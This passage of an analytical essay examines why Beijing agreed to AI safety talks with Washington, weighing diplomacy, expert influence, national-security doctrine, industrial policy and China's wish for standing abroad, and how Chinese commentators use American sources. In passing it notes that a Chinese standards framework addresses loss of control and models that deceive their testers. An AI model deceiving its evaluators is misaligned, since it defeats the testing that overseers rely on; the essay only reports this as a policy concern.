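American officials describe experts as having had little to do with Beijing's change of mind about AI safety talks. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that Beijing first rejected the idea because it was unhappy about export controls and saw the proposal as part of a growing contest over AI. Biden's officials kept raising it, including in conversations between Sullivan and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, until Beijing saw little to lose by agreeing.

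The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi appeared to support an emergency channel in November 2023, and that his delegation in Geneva six months later was doubtful about runaway AI. Xi may have accepted the danger before the officials he sent did, or Beijing may have agreed to talks without worrying much about loss of control. The second explanation fits Gewirtz's account better.

The main events came too close together to separate the effects of diplomacy from those of expert influence by timing alone. In October 2023 China published its Global AI Governance Initiative and IDAIS held its first meeting. The Bletchley summit followed at the start of November, and Biden and Xi met two weeks later. Singer and colleagues believe that Chinese experts' participation in events such as Bletchley helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject. Gewirtz and Sullivan do not mention the experts' influence,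 but they saw mostly their own side of the negotiations and would naturally give weight to their own efforts.

Beijing agreed to talk without having settled its view. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had asked people involved in TC260's second framework about its passages on misuse and loss of control. They said the subject was on the agenda but the government had not decided what to think about it. He partly credits Chinese groups that kept raising safety, though he considers the development of the technology a larger cause.

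Chinese officials were also making the case for safety before Mythos, though Mythos may have made it more urgent. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot safely accelerate without working brakes. Before the May 2026 summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

### Beijing's own reasons

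China might have reached much the same position without foreign advocates. Xi's doctrine of national security covers far more than military threats and espionage, and AI fit easily into it. In February 2025 a Politburo study session grouped AI with natural disasters, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. The revised national emergency plan, published the same week, lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics. Neither step required Beijing to accept foreign arguments about superintelligence. But the doctrine does not explain why TC260 wrote about models that deceive their testers, since much of the early evidence for that behaviour came from foreign laboratories.

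Industrial policy could also have led Beijing to wider AI rules eventually. Sheehan sees a pattern from the internet era that he calls "control, harness, govern". In this pattern, the party first secures its control over information, then spreads the technology through the economy, and finally deals with the social effects. AI rules from 2021 to 2023 fit the first stage, and the "AI+" campaign to apply AI across industries fits the second. The April 2026 rules on AI companions may mark the start of the third. If the pattern holds, stricter rules on severe risks could follow whether or not anyone lobbies for them.

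The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, suggests a less flattering industrial motive. It argues that China is behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. But in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". If Beijing mainly wanted its rivals to slow down, it had reason to encourage those calls, unless it feared having to slow down too.

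Beijing's wish for standing abroad explains more of the record. In June the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, eight years of WAIC and the proposed world AI organisation as evidence of China's contribution, according to China Daily (2026). The association also gives China a seat in discussions among AI safety institutes. Experts still matter under this motive, because a government that wants a place in scientific talks needs scientists whom foreigners respect, and it then gives those scientists a platform to advise it.

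### What Chinese commentators take from the American debate

Chinese writers follow American work on AI as closely as Americans follow theirs, and they can be just as selective. On 1 June 2026, the party newspaper People's Daily (2026) called AI a new frontier for US-China cooperation in *推动人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域*. It cited Henry Kissinger and an MIT Technology Review article in support, and pointed to regular Track 2 talks and the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions as proof that they could work together. This is direct evidence that party writers know of the unofficial talks and find them useful to mention.

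The commentary is mostly about business. It mentions risk only in general terms, without naming loss of control or help with weapons. It describes American companies' ties with China, then lists American restrictions on investment, chip exports and cloud computing as the obstacles to cooperation. It ends with a call for Washington to meet China halfway. *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) describes it as one of Beijing's clearest statements of where AI belongs in US-China relations.

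The headline of Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) claims more than the Chinese text does. The newspaper complains about the controls and promises to defend China's right to develop, but it does not say that Beijing will refuse to discuss safety until Washington lifts them. The two governments later held talks in September while the controls remained. The complaints are better read as what Beijing wants from a wider AI relationship than as a condition for attending a meeting.

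Later articles used American sources more combatively. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation after the summit. In August, People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026) borrowed a contrast from a New York Times commentary, between treating AI like nuclear weapons, which are strictly controlled, and treating it like nuclear energy, which countries can share. The newspaper used it to present China as the country that favours sharing. Americans who quote Chinese rules to argue for regulation at home also look abroad for support for a position they already hold.

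### What outsiders cannot find out

Gewirtz and Sullivan have described how the American government pursued talks, but no Chinese negotiator seems to have published a comparable account. The party does not publish what experts tell the Politburo in private briefings. TC260 invites comments on some drafts, but readers of the final text usually cannot tell who proposed a passage or why the drafters kept it. Singer and colleagues could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government, even after dozens of interviews.

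People inside the system have reasons to slant their accounts. Experts speaking to foreigners may exaggerate their access to leaders, because access makes them worth meeting. The same experts may hide an idea's foreign origin when they present it at home, because officials might distrust it. Foreign work may therefore have influenced a Chinese rule that does not cite it. Officials may also add a favorable citation to foreign work after they have already made their decision.

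If Zhou's working group adopted the framework's yellow lines, or its particular way of combining a model's setting, abilities and possible attackers, outsiders would have good evidence that the framework had supplied an idea. But they could not tell whether Beijing would have written an equally strict standard without it.
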